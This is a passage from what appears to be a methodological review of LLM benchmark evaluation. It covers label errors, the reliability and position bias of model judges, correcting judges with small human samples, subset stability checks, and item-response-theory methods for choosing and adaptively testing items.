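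Wrong labels can also make scores too high. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of the labels are wrong in a widely used set of scanned documents, so a model that always gave the correct category would score about 89.5%. To reach the best reported score, 98.8%, a model has to reproduce at least 89% of the wrong labels, presumably because it learned the same mistakes from the training data. The top models differ by less than a point, so their order may reflect how well they reproduce the wrong labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* raises the same concern about its field, where a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order of systems that score within a point of each other.

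### Rechecking items or buying new ones

Rechecking reference answers usually improves a score's accuracy more than spending the same money on new items. Suppose a model that is truly right 70% of the time takes the 300-item contract-law test. Having a second lawyer answer every item costs $6,000, which would otherwise buy 60 new items. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the model never matches them, its score is 3.5 points too low on average, and sampling error brings the typical error to 4.4 points. Adding 60 items of the same quality reduces the typical error only to 4.3 points, while correcting all the wrong answers reduces it to 2.6.

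At these prices, rechecking is the better use of the budget if more than about 1.5% of the answers are wrong. For a benchmark of 3,000 items the threshold falls to about 0.5%, because sampling error is already small and bias makes up more of the total error. MMLU's error rate of about 6.5% is well above both thresholds. Rechecking actually costs somewhat more than this, since a third lawyer has to decide when the first two disagree.

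For a comparison between two models, buying new items can be better than rechecking existing ones. If both models lose the point on every faulty item, those items add nothing to the comparison, so 300 items with 5% faulty are worth 285 good ones. Rechecking brings that back to 300, while buying 60 more items of the same quality brings it to 342. Rechecking yields more good items only when more than about 17% are faulty. But this calculation assumes that the errors don't favour either model, which was badly wrong in Jin and Zhu's corrected sample. If one model comes out ahead only because it has learned the benchmark's mistakes, adding items makes that false result look more certain.

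A team can recheck only the items most likely to be faulty. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) flags suspicious items with a statistical method that estimates item difficulty and model ability from the models' results. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. At $20 per check, finding one faulty item costs about $25 if the team checks items flagged this accurately, and $400 if it checks items at random and 5% are faulty. Jin and Zhu report that experts confirmed 83% of their AI agent's flags on BIRD and 89% on Spider.

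Checking only the items that strong models fail introduces a bias, because it corrects errors that lower scores but misses those that raise them, such as the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP that models reproduce. The team should also recheck a random sample of the unflagged items. If all 100 items in such a sample are sound, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate among unflagged items is 3.6%, which is low enough for many comparisons but could still shift a model's score by several points.

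## Using model judges in place of human graders

A model judge costs far less than the $10 a lawyer charges to grade an answer in the contract-law example, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it. But its errors tend to follow a pattern, so adding items doesn't average them out. For example, a judge that gives too much credit for length does so on every item, which favors models that write long answers. Human grading has a similar problem when the same few annotators grade every answer, because adding items doesn't average out differences in how strict they are.

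A comparison suffers most when a judge is generous to one model and harsh to another.

### How one judge limits reliability

Anand compares "systems", each of which is a language model with a particular prompt setup. When every system answers the same items and the same judges score all the answers, item difficulty and judge strictness cancel out. Four sources of error remain:

error variance = σ_si²/N + σ_sj²/J + σ_sij²/(N × J) + σ_e²/(N × J × K)

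Here N is the number of items, J is the number of judges and K is the number of times each judge scores the same answer. The four variances measure:

- σ_si²: how much better or worse a system does on particular items than its average suggests
- σ_sj²: how much a judge favours or penalises particular systems on all items
- σ_sij²: how a judge reacts to one system's answer to one item
- σ_e²: how much a judge's score for the same answer changes between repeats

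Reliability is the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that comes from real differences between them. If σ_s² is the variance due to those differences, reliability is σ_s² / (σ_s² + error variance), and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8.

With one judge, J is 1. As N grows, every term with N in its denominator shrinks towards zero, which leaves only σ_sj². Reliability therefore approaches, but never exceeds:

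σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, Anand estimates σ_s² at 0.044 and the limit at 0.60, which implies a σ_sj² of about 0.029. The difference between two systems' scores has twice the error variance of one score, so a measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). The table applies this threshold to MT-Bench with scores from 0 to 5.

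| Judges | Items | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.54 |
| 1 | unlimited | about 0.47 |
| 2 | 30 | about 0.48 |

Using a second judge on 30 items helps almost as much as having unlimited items with one judge. A true gap must be 1.43 times as large as Anand's "minimum detectable difference" to be detected with 80% power.

The formula treats a judge's biases as error, which is right when the claim is about the quality of the answers. The limit does not apply to claims about a particular judge's score, but few readers care about that score for its own sake.

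### Measured limits and published improvements

Anand tested 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt setups each, on random samples of 42 items from MT-Bench, 17 from Arena-Hard and 32 from AlpacaEval 2. A fourth set had 30 items that Anand selected because systems scored very differently on them. Nine judges scored every answer three times. Six of them were current models, from two developers at three levels of capability. The others were a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a copy of one of the six accessed through a different provider.

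| Items | Limit, nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) | Smallest significant gap at full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 / 5 | 0.54 (80 items) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 / 3 | 0.41 (805 items) |
| Selected items | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 / 1 | 1.24 (30 items) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 / 1 | 0.61 (500 items) |

The numbers of judges are for 30 items and three repeats, and the gaps are for one judge from the nine-judge panel. The six-judge column is more useful for choosing a judge today, since few people would pick a weak or outdated one. MT-Bench's unrounded limit of 0.798 is just under the conventional threshold of 0.8, and Anand concludes that no number of items would be enough with one judge. But the 95% interval for that limit runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true limit could be above or below 0.8.

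The gaps needed for significance are large compared with the improvements researchers report. The 60 published improvements in Anand's audit had a median of 0.28 points on a 0–5 scale. The 17 on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17, and all of them were below the 0.54 needed for significance.

That threshold is probably too high for many of these papers. It comes from the nine-judge panel. Under the six-judge limit, with unlimited items and the same variance between systems, the threshold would be about 0.29. The formula also assumes that the two systems are unrelated draws from the 42, but papers often compare a new method with the model it started from. Such systems are similar, so a judge's biases would partly cancel. Even so, a gain of 0.17 points from a single judge is weak evidence.

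An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the judge, because it is computed by resampling only the items. On these four sets, it was too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points on average, and a single judge would put them in the wrong order 45–49% of the time.

When judging calls are the only cost, spreading them over several judges works better than calling one judge repeatedly. For MT-Bench, the best use of 120 calls per system is to have four judges score 30 items once each, and the best use of 1,080 calls is to have ten judges score 108 items once each. The judges should come from different developers, because in a separate test with five open-weight judges, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them. A second copy of one judge, accessed through another provider, added almost no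 independent information.

### The effect of the scoring instructions

The limits above come from a general-purpose rubric. MT-Bench has its own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for its mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. Anand rescored the benchmark with these and compared the two methods on the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges. With MT-Bench's own method, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 on 30 items fell from 18 to 3. The better instructions add no cost per call, but somebody has to write the reference answers.

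Most of that improvement came from spreading the systems' scores further apart. The reported figures imply that the variance between systems roughly doubled, while the smallest significant gap, converted to the same 0–5 scale, fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. Anand changed the wording, scale and reference answers together, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped.

Close to the limit, the number of items needed becomes very sensitive to the target reliability. With MT-Bench's own instructions, a reliability of 0.75 takes two judges on 30 items or one judge on 77. A reliability of 0.78 takes three judges on 30 items or one judge on 209, and one judge can't reach 0.80 with any number of items. In a slightly different fit to the same experiment, the limit was 0.804, and one judge could reach 0.80 with 860 items. Calculated sizes this close to the limit are therefore unreliable.

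### Pairwise judging and position bias

A model judge can score each answer alone or choose the better of two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, described both methods and predicted that absolute scores would change more than pairwise results if the judge changed.

Anand's measurements agree. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items, twice in each presentation order. The single-judge limit rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), based on the 11 systems with complete data. Without the 2023 models, it was still 0.95 to 0.97. The limit for absolute scores therefore doesn't apply to every use of a model judge.

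The limit is high partly because the systems differed so much, with win rates against the baseline ranging from 10% to 87%. One judge can easily rank such a mixed group, but the judge variance in this experiment implies that a gap must exceed about 9 points to be significant, even with unlimited items. At Arena-Hard's 500 items, the threshold is 10.1 points with one judge and 7.5 with two. The median of 53 published win-rate improvements was 7.0 points, and 37 of them fell below the one-judge threshold.

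Pairwise judging also introduces position bias. In Anand's experiment, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This difference is larger than the median published improvement. It varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a constant wouldn't remove the bias.

Other judges favour the second position. *BayesJudge* (2026) gave three judges pairs of summaries in both orders and examined the cases where a judge's choice changed with the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 cases and a much weaker tendency towards the second position. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results remedies this, but doubles the number of judging calls. Only 16% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled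 the order.

Evidence is mixed on whether pairwise judging or absolute scoring is more accurate. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gave five judges 403 pairs of answers, in which one answer used what the model knew about the user appropriately and the other didn't. In pairwise comparisons, the judges picked the right answer 89.0% of the time. With absolute scores from 1 to 5, the right answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and scored lower in about 1%. Counting each tie as half right would give 81%. Much of pairwise judging's advantage therefore comes from forcing the judge to choose where a coarse scale would give a tie.

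A judge that must choose between two answers may also base its choice on a trivial difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when judges gave two answers almost equal absolute scores, they often changed their pairwise choice between repeats. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added features that bias judges in an answer's favor without improving it. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores.

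Absolute scoring also has a position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour score options in certain positions in the rubric's list, and that randomly reordering the list a few times reduces the error for most models.

Pairwise judging in both orders seems the better choice for ranking similar systems whose developers haven't tuned them to score well with the judge. Comparing each of 42 systems with one baseline takes 42 comparisons per item, instead of the 861 needed to compare every pair. However, the resulting win rates depend on the baseline and don't measure whether an answer is good enough to use.

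### Choosing items that separate systems

Benchmark designers can also raise reliability by choosing items on which systems' scores differ. Anand wrote 71 candidate items, including questions with false premises and tasks with several conflicting constraints. A judge from outside the main panel scored five systems on each item twice. Anand kept the 38 items with the largest variance in scores between systems and used 30 of them in the main study.

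The variance between systems on these items was about ten times that on MT-Bench (0.456 against 0.044). But the order of the systems also tends to differ between items that separate them, and the variance from systems doing well on particular items rose from 0.286 to 0.474. With 30 items, the smallest significant gap between systems fell from 2.67 to 1.77 standard deviations of their average scores. The gap was smaller still on Arena-Hard, at 1.57, without this selection step.

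When Anand split the systems into random halves, the items that best separated the systems in one half also tended to separate those in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The selection therefore doesn't seem to reflect only the screening judge's preferences.

After screening, the remaining items no longer represent any range of tasks. An average score on them doesn't estimate how well a model would answer ordinary requests, and a gap between models on them will usually be larger than the gap users would notice. The selected items can also stop distinguishing between models as models improve. Among ten leading models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% of the score variance on the selected items, compared with 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Anyone screening items should use models close in ability to the ones they want to compare, and should keep an unscreened random sample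 for claims about a model's own score.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

More judges and better items make results more repeatable, but the judges may all make the same mistake. Anand also tested judges on SummEval, a set of article summaries with expert ratings. Going from one judge on 10 items to nine judges on 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges' top three systems included 23–32% of the experts' top three, not much better than the 19% expected by chance.

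Human grades on a small random sample can measure the judge's average error, and the analyst can then subtract that error from the judge's score on a large set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name and extended an older technique from survey sampling. For an average score, the estimate is:

estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (human − judge) on the small set

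The second term is, on average, exactly the correction the judge needs, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. If the two sets are separate, with N answers in the large one and n in the small one, the variances add:

standard error = √( variance of judge's scores / N + variance of (human − judge) / n )

Suppose a judge grades 5,000 answers from one model and passes 71% of them. People and the judge both grade another 200 answers. The judge passes 12 that people fail and fails 8 that people pass, so its pass rate on these answers is 4/200, or 2 points, higher than theirs. Subtracting this difference from 71% gives a corrected score of 69%.

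The judge's scores have a variance of about 0.21 and the differences have a variance of about 0.10. The standard error is √(0.21/5,000 + 0.10/200) = 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of 69 ± 4.6. The 200 human grades alone would give ± 6.4. Matching the corrected result's precision with human grades alone would take about 387 grades (0.21 / 0.000542), so using the judge saves 187 human grades. Even if the judge graded unlimited further answers, the result would be only as precise as one from 420 human grades, because the 200 human grades limit the precision.

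Using the uncorrected 71% would give an interval of only ± 1.3 points, but around the wrong value.

The analyst can get a more precise estimate by giving the judge's scores less weight when they are noisy. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives the best weight as the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores. In the example, this weight is 0.16 / (1.04 × 0.21), or 0.73, and it makes the estimate as precise as one from about 453 human grades instead of 387.

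Most expert benchmarks don't have 5,000 spare items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula that takes this into account:

equivalent human grades = n / ( 1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N) )

In this formula, N counts all the answers, including the n that people grade, and ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. In the example above, ρ² is 0.58. If a judge with this correlation grades all 300 of a model's contract-law answers and lawyers grade a random 100 of them, the estimate is about as precise as if lawyers had graded 163 answers. For a model that gets 70% correct, the interval is about ±7 points, compared with ±9 using only the 100 lawyer-graded answers and ±5.2 if lawyers grade all 300. The lawyers cost $1,000 per model instead of $3,000.

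### Comparing two corrected models

To compare two models, the analyst applies the same formula to the difference between their scores on each item. Gao and colleagues tested this on six machine translation datasets with human ratings. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 items with human scores and 800 items without them. With one model judge, the uncorrected 95% intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

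When the large set is much bigger than the small one, the share of human grades saved is about ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the human and judge score differences. A correlation of 0.6 therefore saves about 36% of the human grades. A judge's scores can correlate strongly with human scores on single answers but much less on differences, so a pilot for a comparison should measure the correlation on differences.

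Each model needs its own human-graded answers, because a judge can be more lenient to one than to another. An alternative correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates how often the judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones, then uses those two rates to infer the model's true accuracy from the judge's pass rate. Measuring the rates once and reusing them for every model can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

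A prediction-powered correction with separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when a judge is that poor, instead of searching for a better formula.

Several recent projects apply prediction-powered inference to language models, including *AutoEval Done Right* by Boyeau and colleagues (2025). *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier human preferences determine which pair of models people compare next. The simpler formulas above don't cover that case because they assume a fixed sampling plan.

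### When the correction saves little

A model judge can reduce the number of human grades needed only up to a limit, however many answers it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for right-or-wrong grades, no unbiased method using random samples can make a set of human grades as informative as a set more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true grades. If the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the evaluated model gets items right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human grades.

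A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee even that. In the worked example, the judge agreed with people on 90% of answers from a model that scored about 70%, and the ceiling was 2.4 times the human grades. If the model scores 90% and the judge still agrees on 90% of answers, the judge's mistakes are as common as the model's. With the judge's mistakes split evenly in both directions, ρ² falls to 0.20 and the ceiling to 1.25 times. A judge that passed 95% of answers at random would agree with people 90.5% of the time on a model that scored 95%, but it would save no human grading.

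Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling from real results on MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. They report that earlier applications to language models rarely gained more than 50%. These limits matter most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. The gains can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and detailed reference answers could make checking easier.

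Arawjo's simulations give rough thresholds. At a ρ² of 0.4, adding the judge makes the human grades as informative as about 1.5 times as many human grades alone, and below 0.2 the judge isn't worth using. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per model and rejects fewer than 15. Gao and colleagues found that the usual test based on the normal distribution can produce too many false positives when there are few human grades, and they suggest a permutation test instead.

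People must grade a random sample of answers, since grading only those that look doubtful would misstate the judge's average error. The team should tune the judge's prompt on different answers. If it uses the 200 answers in the example, the judge will look more accurate on them than it is on the other 5,000.

Researchers often skip the correction when their judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a κ of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement, could produce false positives about 37% of the time instead of 5%. For rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one model becomes statistically significant.

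Anand found a false-positive rate of only 2.5%, but that test compared two sets of answers from the same system, so the judge had no consistent reason to favour either set.

### What others need to repeat the grading

A new version of a judge model can score the same items differently, even if its developer presents it as an upgrade. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 to score a fixed set of proposals. Under the new version, 93% of the proposals tied at a single score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Other updates have smaller effects. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 as the judge changed the order of about 5 of 45 model pairs on Arena-Hard.

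Authors should therefore report the judge's exact version, as they should for the models they test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked for unannounced changes by having every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. One judge failed this check because its provider had withdrawn it partway through the study. Open-weight judges avoid that risk, since anyone can keep a copy.

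A judge's grades can vary between runs even when its version is fixed. The two Claude versions changed their verdicts on about 5% and 15% of Arena-Hard items between reruns. Measuring this variation requires new responses from the judge, but some services save money by returning a stored response to a repeated request. Anand initially received identical stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent until the response identifiers revealed the problem. Teams should turn caching off for repeats and keep those identifiers.

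The published record should also include the full prompt, with the rubric, the reference answers and the order of the options, since all of these can change the scores. It should also include settings such as the temperature and the maximum response length. In Anand's study, some judges used up their length limit on reasoning and returned empty responses instead of scores. A rerun that dropped those cases without reporting it would grade a different set of answers.

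Eventually the original judge will become unavailable or obsolete. Fiedler points out that if the team has published the models' answers with the human grades, others can run a new judge on the same answers and calculate a new correction without paying for more human grading. Evaluating a new model still requires human grades of its answers.

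## Running fewer items and checking that the ranking holds

People who rerun a benchmark can save money by running only some of its items. If 100 of a benchmark's 500 items put the models in the same order as all 500, many users need only the 100. This saves little annotation, because somebody has already paid to write the other 400. How many items are enough depends on whether a user wants to rank all the models, identify the best one or get a precise score.

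### Testing stability on existing results

Anyone with item-level scores for several models can test stability without running a model again:

1. Choose a subset size n and draw n items at random, without repeats. If the benchmark has categories, keep their proportions.
2. Recalculate every model's score and rank from those items.
3. Compare the results with the full set, recording the rank correlation, whether the leader is the same and how far each score moved.
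4. Repeat this for at least a few hundred subsets, and record the bad draws as well as the typical ones.
5. Do the same for other sizes and plot agreement against n.

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For M models without ties, it is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / ( M(M² − 1) )

Here d is the difference between a model's rank on the subset and its rank on the full set. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. If the top two of five models swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If the top two of 28 models swap places, the correlation is 0.9995, so it can be close to 1 even when the top model changes. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is easier to interpret because (1 − τ)/2 is the share of model pairs in the wrong order.

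Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, ran this test on a benchmark for AI companions. Each item is a simulated user with a personality and a history. Each of 28 models has a 20-turn conversation with each of 500 users, and model judges grade the conversations. The table shows how well rankings from smaller sets of English conversations matched the ranking from 496 items, based on 100 random subsets of each size.

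| Items | Worst rank correlation in 100 subsets | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| 150 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| 200 | 0.969 | 0.987 |
| 300 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking settles at about 200 items. Two measures need at least 300 because they depend on fewer conversations. How well a model challenges the user's thinking is scored in only about 20% of a typical model's conversations, so 200 items provide about 40 scores. How deeply the user confides in the model depends on the few conversations where the user confides most. Results for single topics need even more items, because a typical topic has 28 of the 500 simulated users and would have about 11 if there were only 200.

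### Why the agreement looks better than it is

A subset shares items, and therefore some sampling error, with the full set, so comparing the two understates how much results vary between separate sets of items. Let V be the variance, across items, of the difference between two models' scores. When we compare the gap between the models on n items with their gap on all N, the variance of the change is V × (1/n − 1/N). For half the items, that is V/N. Between two separate halves, it is V × (2/N + 2/N), or 4V/N, which is four times as large.

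*FLAVOURBENCH* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026) provides data for both comparisons. In each of its 534 cooking tasks, a model picks three ingredients out of eight, and a program has already scored all 56 possible choices. The rankings of 27 models on 5,000 random subsets of 270 tasks had a median rank correlation of 0.952 with the ranking on the full set. The rank correlation between the benchmark's two separately compiled panels of 267 tasks each was only 0.80. The root-mean-square change in a model's rank was 2.4 places in the first comparison and 4.9 in the second, close to the doubling that the formula predicts.

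By the same reasoning, rankings from two separate sets of 200 CompanionBench items would correlate at about 0.96, instead of the 0.987 in the table. The plotted curve also has to reach 1 when n equals N, however noisy the benchmark is, so its flattening near the end is not evidence that the full set is large enough.

A fairer check is to split the items randomly in half and correlate the models' scores on the two halves. If that correlation is r, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the correlation between two separate full-size sets. Scores on FlavourBench's two panels correlated at 0.89, which gives 0.94 for two sets of 534 tasks. Chen and Hayretci get 0.936 from a different calculation, and estimate that 329 tasks would be enough for 0.90.

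Including very good and very bad models also raises the correlation between scores on different sets of items, because almost any set puts those models in the right order. Suppose models get about 70% right on average, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' item scores. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, their scores on two separate sets of 100 items will have a correlation of about 0.9. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the correlation will be about 0.46, even though the items are just as good.

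In CompanionBench, the ranking from the smallest topic, with 19 simulated users, had a correlation of 0.91 with the overall ranking. The English scores ranged from 4.28 to 8.27 on a ten-point scale, and a spread that wide makes a ranking easier to reproduce with few items. The wide range of model sizes in Multilingual GSM-Symbolic had the same effect. The top three models in CompanionBench were much closer, at 8.27, 8.24 and 8.21, and Liu and colleagues treat them as tied. Anyone checking whether a smaller set keeps the ranking should repeat the check with only the models a user might realistically choose between.

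Subsampling also can't reveal errors that the subset and the full set share, such as wrong reference answers or errors in grading. When Liu and colleagues repeated their judging, the new English ranking had a correlation of 0.953 with the first, compared with 0.987 for subsets of 200 items, which reuse the original grades.

### A stable order, a stable winner and a precise score

On FlavourBench, subsets of 270 tasks kept the same leader only 46.1% of the time, although their median correlation was 0.952. They typically shared four of the top five models with the full set. The leader changes so often because the top two scores on the full set were nearly equal, at 65.1 for Grok 4.6 and 65.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 101 of the 351 pairs of models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and the test could not clearly separate the 16 models in the top group. The 534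 tasks are enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to identify the best one. A fresh set of tasks would probably change the leader even more often than these overlapping subsets did.

A precise score is a separate requirement, because a subset can be too easy or too hard for every model at once. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derive the typical size of this common shift for M models with similar score variance:

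common shift = σ × √( (N − n) / (n(N − 1)) ) × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's item scores and ρ is the average correlation between models. For 100 items out of 1,000, with 20 models at 70% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the common shift is about 3 points. This shift leaves the ranking unchanged but makes every score wrong in the same direction. Testing more models barely reduces it, because ρ stays the same.

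Someone who publishes a ranking from a subset should separately report the rank correlation, how often the leader changed, and the typical error in a score. If the claim is about the winner, a paired test between the top two models is more informative than any rank correlation.

### Choosing items with item response theory

Instead of drawing a subset at random, evaluators can use earlier models' results to choose informative items. Many methods use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Its common two-parameter form gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

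P = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−a(θ − b)) )

The model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b, are on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. If the model's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. An item with low discrimination is of little use for estimating ability, and the low discrimination is often due to a wrong reference answer.

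Estimating a and b takes results from many models on every item. With those values, an analyst can run a new model on just a few items and find the θ that makes its right and wrong answers most probable. The formula then predicts the model's chance of success on each item it hasn't attempted.

The best-known use of this idea is tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo et al., 2024). The method groups items with similar parameters and picks one representative from each group. A new model answers only those items. One estimate of the model's full score averages its results on them, weighted by group size. Another fills in the remaining items with the formula's predictions. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two.

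tinyBenchmarks used 100 items to estimate models' scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, to within about 2 points on average. For a model that gets 70% right, the score on 100 random items would be off by an average of about 3.7 points, and matching the method's accuracy would take roughly 330 random items. Models at the time were much weaker than today's, and MMLU no longer separates the leading ones.

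One ability per model may be too few for a benchmark that mixes several skills. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a multidimensional version, in which each model has several abilities and each item has a weight for each of them. But Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried multidimensional models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* and got worse results than with one ability per benchmark.

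### Adaptive testing

Hofmann and colleagues give each model different items, as some computerised exams do for students. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of θ and chooses the unused item with the most Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow that estimate:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model when the model has a 50% chance of passing it. An item that the model has a 95% chance of passing gives about a fifth as much. For a given chance of passing, doubling the item's discrimination parameter, a, quadruples the information. Choosing the most informative items therefore gives strong models hard items and weak models easy ones, and rarely selects items that discriminate poorly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety tests.

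To test the method, Hofmann and colleagues estimated item parameters from 102 models on a public leaderboard. They then evaluated six other models on six benchmarks, each model at between 61 and 94 points during training. They used two measures, and lower is better on both. The first was the error in predicting a model's rank on another test of the same ability from its rank on the benchmark. The second was how much scores fluctuated between training steps, relative to the total improvement.

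| Method, 100 items | Average error in rank | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank, and adapting the items accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues criticised methods based on item response theory for making scores noisier. The tinyBenchmarks result supports their criticism, but adaptive selection largely removes the problem. The advantage in rank shrinks as the number of items grows. With 500 items, the average error was 9.1 for random selection and 8.3 for adaptive selection.

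Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 known labelling errors on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

An adaptive test can stop once its estimate is precise enough, rather than after a fixed number of items. In one training run, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing when the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. *BayesAME* (2026) offers a similar option for users who care more about reliability than cost and don't know in advance how many items they need.

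These advantages are clearest for a laboratory that tests the same model repeatedly during training. But in published comparisons, adaptive testing may give two models mostly different items, so McNemar's test can use only the few they share. Readers also have to trust the estimated difficulties, and they can't tell from θ what percentage of tasks a model can do.

### Models stronger than the ones used for fitting

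Most methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a few items work badly when the model is better than all earlier ones, and developers often want to test such models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method estimated a new model's full score after the model was run on only 50 items.

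In one test, the earlier and new models were random draws from the same collection. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table shows the average error in points.

| Method, 50 items | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
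| tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When new models are similar to those already tested, learning from the earlier results clearly helps, and how the items are chosen matters little. A regression on a random sample did better than the tinyBenchmarks method, which selects items carefully. For stronger models, the same regression was off by almost 14 points because the relationship it had learned from weak models no longer held. Even with 200 items, its error was 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the simple average of a random sample.

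The last method in the table is the safest of those that use earlier results. It predicts the new model's score on every item from the earlier models' scores, then uses the random sample to correct the average prediction, much as a small set of human labels corrects a model judge. For stronger models, though, it reduced the error by only 12.6% with 50 items and 2.3% with 200.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, for stronger models, 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points, while no method did better than 4.0 with 50. They state that a random sample twice as large beats every other method for similar models too, but their own averages don't support this. For those models, 100 random items had an average error of 3.3 points, while the best method reached 2.7 with 50.

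Their test of stronger models is severe because it leaves a gap between the weakest half and the top 30%. A developer would usually have results from models only slightly worse than the new one. Ling and colleagues ran milder tests. When they chose items using older models and tested newer ones, the average error was 2.01 points for random subsets and 2.27 for tinyBenchmarks. When they chose items using weaker models and tested stronger ones, the errors were 2.02 and 2.46. Their main experiments used only five earlier models, which puts tinyBenchmarks at a disadvantage, but nothing in either study suggests that it beats random selection on stronger models.

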